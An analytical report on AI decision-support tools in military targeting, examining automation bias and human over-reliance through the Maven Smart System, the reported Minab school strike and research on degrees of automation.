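# Designing AI decision-support tools for defence and intelligence: added capability and human over-reliance

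## What decision-support tools do, and what over-reliance on them means

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person information, predictions or recommendations, which that person may accept or reject. Such tools date from the 1970s, and the early ones followed rules that engineers had written by hand, so a given input always produced the same output. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its speed and fuel. Newer tools use machine learning, in which training adjusts a model until its outputs fit a large body of examples. An officer who doubts the range calculation can redo it by hand, but there is no formula to redo when a trained model labels a grey shape in a satellite image, so an officer who doubts the label must go back to the image or find another source.

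### The tool recommends, a person decides

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. A decision-support tool gives its output to a person, who then decides what to do about it. The underlying software can be much the same in both. An image-recognition model can help steer a missile or propose a label to an analyst. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. It covers only cases where a human uses a system to make a decision, which excludes missile terminal guidance and the control of drone swarms.

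For years, international debate on military AI centred on autonomous weapons and possible rules for them. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the debate began to widen in 2023, and reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine drew policymakers' attention to decision-support tools in particular during 2025.

In practice, the distinction between a decision-support tool and a weapon that picks its own targets depends largely on what the person does between seeing the output and acting on it. If an officer approves every output unread, the software is still a decision-support tool by definition, but the results will differ little from those of such a weapon. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens human judgement, when it may also weaken it. They describe a worry that decision-makers will merely rubber-stamp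 its outputs. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports a related complaint about pace from critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026.

### What appears on the screen

Object detection marks things of interest in imagery. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, uses computer vision to help identify targets. MetaConstellation, a platform sold by the American software company Palantir, gathers data from satellites, radars and other sensors. Its computer-vision models find and track vehicles, structures and changes in terrain, and users can set rules that trigger an alert. Much of what outsiders know about MetaConstellation comes from Palantir itself, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) remark in *Stop Saying "AI"* that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without further scrutiny.

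Summaries condense material that nobody has time to read or hear in full. Primer, another American firm, markets a system for intercepted radio traffic. The company says the system filters out music and non-Russian audio, translates the remaining speech into English and reduces it to a few bullet points. An analyst who reads only the bullet points cannot see what the model left out.

A target nomination proposes a person, building or piece of equipment for possible attack. The best-known tool for producing them is Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces have used in Gaza. As Wood and colleagues describe it, Lavender is essentially a database of people. It combines features such as messaging metadata, social-media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, then ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Most of this account comes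 from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, and some of it remains disputed, including how long officers spent on each name.

Finally, there are courses of action, the plan options that a staff puts to its commander. Software can generate these options, estimate how each would turn out and rank them. There are few public examples. Probasco and colleagues list Wolf Howl, a project of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, whose developers promise that commanders will be able to wargame different strategies within a set time frame or risk tolerance. That is a statement of intent, and there is some reason for caution because Probasco and colleagues also note that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. A vehicle label can at least in principle be checked on the day, but a ranking of plans is harder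 to check because it depends on a forecast of what an enemy will do.

Products often combine several of these outputs. A platform may detect a vehicle, summarise the reports about it, nominate it as a target and suggest which unit should strike it, so a mistaken label at the start affects every later step.

### The objection to the word "AI"

Wood and colleagues think that debates about "military AI" go wrong because the term covers very different systems. In their view, whether "AI" is acceptable in the armed forces is too vague a question. They sort the systems into decision support, autonomous targeting, the optimisation of processes such as maintenance and refuelling, and military bureaucracy, and they argue that a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. A face-recognition product may work worse on some ethnic groups than on others. A product that transcribes radio traffic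 doesn't process faces, but it may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious because it wasn't trained on the dialect. A search engine for Pentagon regulations has neither problem.

The objection seems right about how systems fail. It is weaker against a study of how people depend on them, because users of decision-support tools all have to decide whether to accept the output. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the human tendency to favour automated output appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for the result, so a finding about pilots may not hold for analysts reading summaries.

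This report covers machine-learning software that detects objects, summarises reports, nominates targets or proposes plans for a person who makes the final decision. That includes language models when analysts and staff officers use them for such work, but not weapons that choose their own targets or systems that schedule engine repairs.

### Too much reliance and too little

Over-reliance means depending on a tool more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. Suppose a detector labels 95% of vehicles correctly in desert imagery but only 60% in snow. An analyst who trusts the labels equally in both settings relies on them too much in snow, whatever the detector's average accuracy.

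Automation bias is people's tendency to favour a machine's output over their own checking or contrary evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which the user acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which the user misses a problem because the tool raised no alert. Research on aviation and monitoring tasks found both kinds of error long before today's software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

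Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that standing procedures could also cause it by instructing personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The responsibility would then lie with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, and training operators to be more sceptical would not fix the problem. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) identifies two more biases, framing effects and confirmation bias, as highly relevant to decision support. For example, an analyst who already expects missile launchers in a certain valley will more readily accept it when the software labels one there.

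The opposite of over-reliance is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a tool's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement. Designers aim for appropriate reliance, in which people accept the tool's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

In a hypothetical case, an analyst is looking at an overhead image of a long vehicle half hidden by netting, and the tool labels it "missile launcher". The label is either right or wrong, and she either accepts or rejects it.

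| | She accepts the label | She rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| **The vehicle is a launcher** | Correct use. The launcher goes into her report. | Right advice lost. She reports a truck, and the launcher remains free to fire. |
| **The vehicle is a water truck** | Error of commission. A water truck goes into the report as a launcher, and someone may attack it. | Correct rejection. The truck and its driver stay off the target list. |

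Reliance is appropriate in the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table. The table does not cover errors of omission. If the tool draws no box around a second launcher under the trees, and the analyst has come to look only where there are boxes, she will miss the launcher without having had a recommendation to accept or reject. Even a supervisor who audits every recommendation she handled will not find the mistake.

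One cell is also weak evidence of the analyst's state of mind. She may accept a wrong label after a long, careful look at a poor image, which is more bad luck than over-reliance. If she accepts forty correct labels without checking any of them, the results won't show that she skipped the checks until a label is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues scored real people on the same four outcomes, in an aircraft-identification task with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Where the algorithm's advice was wrong, the public followed it in an estimated 18.2% of trials and the cadets in 8.3%. In both groups, the study classed about 45% of all counted trials as rejections of right advice. This figure covers anyone who did not switch answers, so it does not separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. The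 trial counts also come close to the total number of easier trials with algorithmic advice, which suggests that the figure includes people who had already given the right answer.

### Why both failures cost lives

During the 2026 war with Iran, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, an AI system with access to signals intelligence and open-source data had led analysts to believe, wrongly, that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. CNN reported the episode on 18 September. Humans were still involved, and *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) treats the episode as a sign that having a "human in the loop" should give little comfort.

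A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in the same war reportedly killed 168 people. It does not show that anyone over-relied on software, although commentators often bring it up when discussing over-reliance. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) relays press reports that Maven suggested targets during the campaign, but also that nobody has established whether it nominated the school, which had probably been on US target lists for years. A preliminary Pentagon review pointed to an intelligence error about the location. The strike shows the harm that an outdated entry on a target list can do when it gets through a chain of approval.

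The standard case of operators wrongly rejecting a machine's advice is from 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov also overrode a machine, but he was right. His early-warning system detected an apparent American missile launch, which he judged to be false and did not report to his superiors. A standing order to believe the computer would have spared the airliner, but it would also have made Petrov report a false alarm of nuclear attack.

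Under-reliance probably gets too little attention. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. An attack on a water truck may well lead to an inquiry, but if an analyst dismisses a label that correctly identifies a launcher, and the launcher later kills soldiers, the dismissed label may never come up.

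### The design problem

A tool that needed a full human check of every output would save almost no work. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, US drones in the Middle East had collected more than 4 million hours of video by 2019. At 2,000 working hours a year, 2,000 people would need a year to watch it once. Object detection is meant to spare them from doing so. A more capable tool therefore saves more work only if people check its output less, which means they miss more of its errors.

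In a hypothetical example, a tool labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 100 wrong. The analyst checks every label and catches four errors in five, so 20 wrong labels get past her. Her unit then buys a better tool, which gets only 20 wrong. Because the new tool is so accurate, she checks only one label in ten. She will see about two of the wrong labels and catch one or two, so about 18 get past her. If she had kept checking every label, only four would have. The better tool has saved her time, but almost as many errors get past her as before.

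That may be a good arrangement, since the analyst makes nine hundred fewer checks, slightly fewer errors get through, and she can spend the time saved on images that no tool handles well. But a commander who believes that a person has verified each label is mistaken about nine labels in ten. The example also assumes that the analyst still spots errors as well as she did before, which may be optimistic. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

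Analysts also don't always keep the time that a tool saves them. Probasco and colleagues warn that assumptions about speed and staffing can put commanders under pressure to "do more with less". A unit that has cut posts has to fill them again before it can return to fuller checks.

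## How a targeting platform turns data into a recommendation

The Maven Smart System is the US military's flagship AI targeting platform, and enough about it is public to follow a target from the first sensor reading to the order to strike. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took its place. "Maven" still refers to the wider programme, which includes the models that recognise objects in imagery. The Maven Smart System is the software that displays their output to users, along with much other information.

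The fullest public description of Maven Smart System is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It draws on official demonstrations, press reports, unpublished Palantir documents and *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Much of it therefore describes how the platform's makers intend it to work. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. If Palantir is right that the number doubles every six months, it had about 80,000 a year later.

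### From sensors to a single map

The platform first brings together data from many sources, often in incompatible formats. By Manson's count, it drew on 179 sources in 2024 at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. These included drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to combine the data by hand, sometimes with printouts from terminals in different locations. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, recalls that gathering the data took 97% of their time and left 3% for analysis.

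An analyst who collected her own printouts knew which terminals she had visited, but a platform user may not be able to tell whether a source has nothing to report or was never connected. The worst known targeting error of the Iran war involved an unconnected source.

Computer-vision models then search the imagery. When a model finds a possible target in live drone or satellite video, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. The box is meant to save the user from searching the rest of the frame, though she still can, and she may never open footage in which no model marked anything. However, some of the drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan went entirely unreviewed, so for that footage even a fallible model would not have replaced a human reviewer.

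The models' error rate is uncertain. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (March 2026) reports, citing Defense Department data, that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. This is usually compared with 84% for human analysts. Both percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the object, the sensor and the weather. The 60% could also mean either that the models mislabel 40% of what they mark, which invites errors of commission, or that they miss 40% of the vehicles, which invites errors of omission. CSIS writes that the platform has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024 but gives no detection rate, so the 60% may well be out of date.

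Camouflage is one reason to expect a targeting platform to miss targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. His drones are a different product from Maven, but a net over a vehicle can hide it from either system's cameras.

Even a correct detection can lead to an attack on the wrong people, because detecting a vehicle does not identify who is in it. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's models detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) retells the account of a survivor who says he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected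 his claim.

Next, the software combines the detections with the other sources on one map, which every user sees live. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that people previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. That was slow, but someone handled the data at each transfer and had a chance to question it. Now the user sees a marker at a location. She can move between the sources without leaving the platform, but she has to choose to do so, and a marker based on this morning's video may look much like one based on a ten-year-old database entry.

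### From the map to an order

A site or object can become a proposed target because a model detects it in live video, as with a moving vehicle, or because analysts entered it in a military database, perhaps years earlier. A former senior defence official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, says that designating a building involves several layers of oversight, but that it might not get another review until someone considers a strike.

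Commanders can then use the platform to list candidate targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A ranking by importance can hide how strong the evidence is for each target. For example, a naval headquarters stays near the top of the list if the navy has moved out and nobody has corrected the record.

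Users review the labels the models propose and can confirm or reject each one. CSIS calls this quick and straightforward, and concludes that the platform can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement. Its evidence is that the interface lets people validate the labels, which shows that users can check them, but not that they do. Manson describes a targeter clicking "accept, accept, accept", though the clicks alone don't show whether the targeter had looked at the images.

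On paper, many people review a target as it moves through what the military calls the kill chain: intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews. Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026, which ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), places Maven between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. The lawyer near the end of the chain is therefore likely to read much the same entry as the analyst before her, and if that entry is wrong, the successive reviews are not independent checks on it.

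Weapon pairing matches the target to something that can hit it. An algorithm proposes and ranks the available options, and in public demonstrations the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The platform also holds information about nearby civilian populations. But the user chooses from a list, and someone has to think of any options it leaves out, such as waiting to strike a building until evening, when it is empty. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams worked partly on developing lower-risk ways to strike, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has dismantled most of those teams.

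Finally, someone approves the strike. A user can order it from the same screen and watch the result on video. US doctrine makes commanders responsible for the decision, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, says humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. By this point the commander has a named target, a location, a weapon and a series of completed steps. The commander will learn of doubts an analyst had years ago only if the analyst recorded them somewhere that feeds into the platform.

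### Where the language model comes in

Object detection came first, and language models came later. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, onto classified networks. Claude runs inside Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, through which the Maven Smart System uses language models.

It works mostly with text. Users can ask questions in ordinary language, upload documents for analysis and set up assistants for particular jobs. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns in them over time. He said they help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action. Another feature helps staff work out which intelligence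 they may share with allies.

Military Times goes further and reports that Claude ranks targets "semi-autonomously" and drafts a legal justification for each strike, though CSIS doesn't mention legal drafting. If the report is right, this affects legal review, one of the more important checks in the process, because the lawyer starts with a draft that already argues for the strike. Some of the other evidence is thin. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield and receives proposed courses of action, but the company was still planning the features shown.

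A language model's summary is harder to check than an object detection, mainly because the evidence isn't next to the claim. A yellow box appears on the image it refers to, so a user can compare the two at a glance. A paragraph about a month of enemy movements draws on many images, and to confirm it the user would have to go back through the detections, which is the work the model was supposed to spare her. She would have to do this even if the paragraph contained none of the errors that language models are prone to.

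Claude's future in the platform is uncertain. During contract talks in 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "any lawful use" and drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, though CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would run in Maven. If another model replaces Claude, users who have learned where Claude tends to go wrong would have to learn where the new model does.

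### The reported gains

The best-known staffing figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises held by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. CSIS quotes an assessment of the exercises in 2023 and 2024, which found that the corps, with roughly 20 people, could match the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history. Even if the comparison overstates the software's benefit, the difference is a hundredfold, so the real saving in staff could still be large. However, the corps was in an exercise and the 2003 cell was in a war, and the assessment, as quoted, gives no error rate for either.

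On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, the United States used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before. An anonymous official in Manson's book credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. From a base of about 100 targets a day, that gives 1,000 and then 5,000.

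The 5,000 is best read as a claim about how many targets the process could handle. Centcom had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That averages about 460 a day. The first day was also unusual because the opening strikes used "preselected lists of targets", according to a letter released by Senator Kaine's office (2026). Staff therefore did not find and approve a thousand targets from scratch in 24 hours. The number of strikes in a day also depends on how many missiles and aircraft are ready.

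The clearest evidence that the platform saves staff time comes from drawing up target lists. Officials told Bloomberg that this took hours in past conflicts, but that much of it took several minutes before the attack on Iran. Perhaps the best argument for the platform is that staff could spend the saved hours checking the list, if commanders leave them free to do so. If a cell of 20 people worked in two shifts and had to review 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. With 5,000 targets, each would get less than three minutes, and more errors would probably slip through. In February the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming first day, which the same officials said shortened the time for finalising targets.

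### The Minab school strike

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on that first day. Bloomberg reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, and the monitoring group Airwars (2026) reports at least 157. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. In the accounts published so far, the mistake began with a database record that was years out of date, not with a model misreading an image.

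The school building had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that satellite images from 2013 show a single site, while images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school had its own website.

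In 2019 a US intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets in Iran noticed changes to a building and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Bloomberg first reported this in June (*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

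The platform had language models and more than 150 data inputs, but it depended on the official database, MIDB, to identify what a building was. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to type in changes. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote of its "long-standing deficiencies". Its more automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule.

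As war approached, analysts hurried to update records on thousands of targets. They began with mobile targets and those that most threatened US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft, according to Antena 3 CNN's *Culisele atacului american*, which cites a July CNN report. They left fixed sites for later, and the bombing started before they had finished. Many entries on the strike list were based on intelligence more than ten years old.

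The Minab site went into Maven with its old IRGC classification and, in Bloomberg's words, "emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". Earlier reports had left open whether the platform nominated the school. Bloomberg's wording suggests that Maven was more closely involved in the decision, but the recommendation could still have come from the software, from staff who used it, or from both.

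Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is not clear why they expected this, but they may have assumed that a platform that combines more than 150 inputs also compares them with each other.

On this account, Minab was an error of omission, in which staff took the absence of an alert as a sign that the record was sound. But if the platform had no function for finding outdated intelligence, the absence of an alert was no evidence about the record. Checking the recommendation against the official database might not have helped much either, since the two would have agreed.

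*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports, citing CNN, that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that old records needed rechecking, and that commanders set them aside to move quickly. According to Antena 3 CNN, a senior officer had to approve a flagged target before it could go on the list. If the school's record carried such an alert, the commanders had a correct warning and went ahead anyway, which is closer to what happened aboard the Vincennes than to a case where the tool gave no warning.

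Both accounts may be true of different people. A commander could have known that the records were old and accepted the risk, while staff further down the chain saw an approved target with no alert in Maven and assumed that someone had checked it. An alert about the age of the records would also not have singled out the school if a large share of the entries were more than ten years old. All of this comes from anonymous officials, none of whom has said publicly which screen displayed the alerts or who read them.

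Two other checks might have caught the error. Centcom's civilian-harm team, which Hegseth's cuts had reduced from ten people to one, did not review the site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and Bloomberg's sources could not say whether one would have raised questions. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional process in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom did vet targets before the war, so either the vetting missed the error or the school was never vetted.

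### Who was to blame, and what changed

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg there was no evidence of this, and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract sets out. A contract is a poor place for such a warning, because the staff who need the warning will probably never read the contract.

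Former military officials had made a similar argument in March. "Humans — not AI — are to blame", they told the news site Semafor, according to Military Times, and they pointed to the stale data that people had fed into Maven. They seem right about where the error started. But their argument does not answer the criticism of how Centcom depended on the software, because over-reliance is also a human error. If staff stopped looking for outdated records because they thought the software would find them, then people were at fault, partly for how they had come to use it.

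Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. They look for factors that would disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions have already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it is hard to judge how well they work without knowing how many anomalies they missed or how many false alarms they raised.

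Automated checks might have caught the error at Minab, depending on which data they could reach. A review of the official database alone would not have found the 2019 remark, which was stored elsewhere. Comparing the target with recent satellite images, a public map or the school's website might well have prompted a warning. Some targeting experts hope for automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps, and in June the Pentagon introduced a similar effort that uses AI agents.

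In February, staff who expected Maven to flag bad intelligence were apparently wrong about what it did. The new functions will make that expectation partly correct, so future staff will have a better reason to assume that someone has checked any target without a flag. The functions could still reduce errors overall, but only if users know which problems the software looks for and which it doesn't.

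The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported that the general who led the investigation submitted a first version in April, and that Centcom was still holding it in July. Cohen's sources also said that nobody had ordered the in-depth intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike, though a US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace it. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest, while Congress considered provisions to force their release.

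A UN fact-finding mission has reported that the school was "the intended point of impact", as Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* notes. This fits a wrong entry on a target list better than a stray missile. The mission also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime. Neither finding shows what Maven displayed about the site, how long anyone looked at the entry, or whether the software or a person put it forward for the first day. The unreleased report may answer those questions.

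### Has Maven reduced civilian harm?

Judging whether a platform makes targeting more or less accurate overall requires comparing many strikes. Shabibi attempts this for Somalia in an article that Airwars and The Intercept published jointly in November 2026. The Intercept's version is titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

Somalia is a reasonable case to examine because Maven was deployed there early. According to Manson, its models reached Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Shabibi concludes that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI, and that there is no evidence the AI reduced it.

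Outsiders can't tell whether the software caused the increase, because the number of US strikes that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified and they can't compare strikes with AI to strikes without it. They can compare the years before and after December 2017, but the Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier that year. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. More strikes would mean more civilian deaths with or without a vision model. Counting deaths per strike would correct for the number of strikes, but looser rules about whom to attack could raise that figure too.

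Shabibi's more modest claim, that there is no evidence of reduced harm, is easier to defend. Advocates say these systems make targeting more accurate, so it is fair to expect some sign of this where the US military has used them for years. A large increase in strikes could, however, hide a modest gain in accuracy. The models of 2017 are also a weak guide to those of 2026. A better test would need Pentagon records of which strikes used the models, what the models marked, and who was actually there.

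## How added capability changes human checking

Even if the Pentagon released its records on Maven, the accuracy of the models would only partly explain how many errors end in a strike. That number also depends on the share of errors that people catch, which tends to shrink as a tool becomes more accurate. Under some conditions, more errors get through than before the tool improved.

### Why people check a reliable tool less

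Checking takes time, and the better the tool, the less often a check finds an error. Suppose an analyst needs three minutes to check a label and recognises four out of five wrong labels. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, she catches an error about every 38 minutes of checking. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, catching one takes more than six hours. If other work is waiting, she has good reason to do that instead.

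Her reason is only as good as her estimate of the tool's accuracy, which she is poorly placed to make. When she accepts a wrong label without checking it, she usually never finds out and counts it as a success, so the tool seems better to her the less she checks. Her estimate also comes from the images she has handled so far. If most of those showed desert, she has learned little about the tool's accuracy in snow.

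People also pay less attention once a tool works well. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, tested its Autopilot driving software in 2016. He wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, and that he knew this wasn't a recommended use. Weeks later, another driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. That driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. McNeill's email suggests that people can know a tool's limits and still stop watching it.

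The evidence is mixed on whether having other work makes people more likely to miss a tool's errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes clinicians as least likely to catch errors when the tool has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors, found that neither interruptions nor harder tasks affected the number of automation-bias errors. Lyell and Coiera's review of 40 studies, six of them from health care, also found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically when they were diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and when the output took a lot of effort to verify. Giving analysts fewer tasks might help, but an analyst who only reads summaries may still miss errors in them.

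Users may check a tool's output more often when they can see that it makes mistakes, which would explain why the review found fewer automation-bias errors where accuracy varied. This doesn't justify making tools less accurate. In the prescribing experiment, prescribing errors fell dramatically when the alerts were right, although participants missed errors that the software failed to flag and acted on some wrong alerts.

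Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, called the general problem the "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and be able to take over when they have to. On this view, engineers can't solve the problem by making the automation more reliable, unless it becomes so reliable that nobody needs to take over.

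### Better routine work, worse recovery

A tool can gain capability by doing the same job more accurately or by doing more of the job. Doing more of the job raises its degree of automation, which is how many stages of a task the machine performs and how much of each. Researchers usually distinguish four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software that marks vehicles and also proposes which to attack has a higher degree of automation than software that only marks them.

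The main attempt to measure the effects is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (DOA). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They report that more automation improved people's performance and reduced their workload while the automation worked, but made their performance worse when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

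The researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and again by result. They calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The averages were as follows.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
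| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing the current state of the system) | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures show how consistently results followed the degree of automation, not how large the differences were. The researchers recorded a tie when a difference was not statistically significant, so a small experiment could easily produce a zero. Students took part in all but four of the experiments, mostly doing tasks they had only just learned.

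The figure for breakdowns is also less relevant to decision-support tools than it looks, because it covers cases in which the automation stopped and participants had to do the task by hand. A wrong recommendation on a working screen is harder to notice than a targeting platform going offline, and the meta-analysis counted errors of omission and commission under situation awareness rather than breakdowns. Five experiments showed a loss of situation awareness with more automation, four showed no effect and two showed a gain.

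The most striking result comes from the six experiments in which automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Their average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. This explanation is plausible, and it would matter for tools that pair targets with weapons or rank courses of action. However, judging by the published results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 justifies further investigation but not a firm conclusion.

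### Nuclear crews who did not show the trade-off

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same effect among professionals. Licensed crews worked in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. They worked without automated support and with three degrees of it, provided by a computer system that helped them follow operating procedures. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, but the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

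Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier conference slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), give some of the statistics. The improvement in awareness was at the edge of significance (p = 0.05). But the crews themselves reported more "out-of-the-loop" difficulty, in which operators lose track of what the automation is doing, and this result was statistically stronger. The slides also describe a related experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. This experiment is weaker evidence about professionals because most participants were engineers who worked alone, although a later table in the slides lists them as licensed operators.

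That table compares six studies from complex work settings, including aviation and drone control. It shows no study in which more automation lowered awareness or worsened the handling of failures, though some studies did not measure one or the other. Only two showed the expected gain in routine performance. One was a simulator study of airline pilots, which the 2014 meta-analysis cites as an example of the trade-off because the pilots did worse when the automation was wrong. The table omits that result, so the evidence against the trade-off looks somewhat more uniform than it is.

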